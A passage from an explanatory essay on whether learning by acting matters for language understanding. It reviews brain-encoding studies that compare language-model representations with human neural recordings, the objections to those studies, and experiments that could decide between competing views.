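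Rao and colleagues argue that today's models also lack compositional structure, meaning that a system builds complicated things from reusable parts. Someone who goes to buy avocados has to leave the house, drive and park, and can use the same routines to go to work. A building consists of rooms and the rooms of corridors, so a person who has learned one kind of room can find the way around a new building that contains it. Rao and colleagues say that today's models instead treat their input as one flat sequence, and cite failures at long-range planning and unfamiliar puzzles. Some of this evidence is already out of date, since GPT-6 Astra solved most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and reduced them to short sets of rules. Game scores can't show whether the network's internal organisation resembles the brain's hierarchy.

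Neither component requires people to control their inputs. People can remember a film scene by scene, and they can also divide things they only look at into parts, such as the two loops of a handwritten 8. Acting gives both abilities more material, because reusable routines like parking are actions.

### Similar activity in people who only listen

Several experiments suggest that a system that has never acted does not represent language very differently from a brain. We would expect a large difference if acting shaped everything about how a brain represents the world. Researchers give the same text to a person and a model, and take the model's internal numbers for each word, h. On one part of the text, they fit weights w so that w·h comes as close as possible to the activity recorded at a place in the brain. They then check how well the same weights predict the activity for the rest of the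 text.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) applied this method to 43 models and to recordings of people who read sentences or listened to stories. For the sentences, the best models predicted nearly all of the activity that any model could be expected to predict from such noisy recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, while skill at other language tasks made little difference. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein et al., 2022) used electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. GPT-2's representation of a word predicted some of the brain activity from before the patients heard it, which the researchers took as a sign that the brain was predicting the word.

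Goldstein's group extended the comparison in two 2025 studies. One found that deeper layers of a language model correspond to later activity in the brain's language areas, so the order of processing is also similar. The other recorded about 100 hours of ordinary conversation from four patients and found that a speech model's representations predicted the patients' brain activity during both listening and speaking. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 almost reached its best match with brain recordings after only 100 million words of training, so this similarity doesn't depend on the huge amounts of text used to train commercial models.

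Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth object to the conclusion that brains and language models must be doing the same thing. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), they show that next-word prediction is not the best explanation of why some representations match the brain and others don't. Within a language model, the layers that best predict the next word match the brain less well than other layers. Antonello and Huth suggest that language models match the brain well because they capture many features of language, such as grammar and meaning, which any system that understands language would need.

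The brain activity before a word also has another possible explanation. Someone who hears "peanut butter" has just heard "peanut" when "butter" begins, and GPT-2's representation of "butter" contains information about the word before it. That representation may therefore predict the brain's response to "peanut", which would make it look as if the brain expected "butter". Inés Schönmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sounds of the speech and with fixed numerical codes for each word. Neither can predict anything, yet the same pattern appeared. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team used. When they chose test items at random, as is common, a measure based only on how close together in time the recordings were predicted them better than the language models did.

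A system that has only predicted text learns representations that help to predict activity in a human brain, so a learner that never acted can represent language in a broadly similar way to people. But the patients had learned their language over years of talking, which still shaped their brains while they sat still for half an hour. The experiments compare what the two systems have learned, and provide little evidence about how either of them learned it or what it can do with the knowledge.

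### What would settle it

There are three main views of how much acting on inputs matters. In 2024, Pezzulo, Parr and their co-authors treated it as a difference in kind, arguing that understanding has to be grounded in interaction, though three of them later softened this view. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as a difference of degree that shrinks as the loop between a model's outputs and inputs tightens. Scott Alexander treats it as one of several consequences of brains and language models being trained on different prediction tasks.

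A difference in kind between learning by acting and learning from recordings would look more likely if models kept failing at some task no matter how many recordings of other systems' actions they trained on, but mastered it after a short period of acting themselves. A second model trained on recordings of that period would also have to keep failing. V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from other people's recordings, which counts against a difference in kind for that skill.

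If the difference is one of degree, abilities should improve gradually as feedback becomes faster and more complete. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the results of their own actions, varying only whether the results arrived within a second, a day or several months. Steady improvement as the delay shortened would support Kulveit and colleagues, while a new ability that appeared only below some delay would count against them.

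Alexander's view predicts that changes unrelated to control would close much of the gap in data efficiency. The BabyLM results give this some support, because model design and training objective made more difference than interaction, but the interaction was crude. Frank's κ would allow a sharper test. Researchers could train small models on as much language as a child receives, with and without pictures of the scene, and with and without the chance to ask questions. If κ rose well above 1 in a model that received language and pictures but couldn't ask questions, action would not be needed to explain children's accelerating progress. If κ rose only in the models that could ask questions, control would explain much of the difference in data efficiency.
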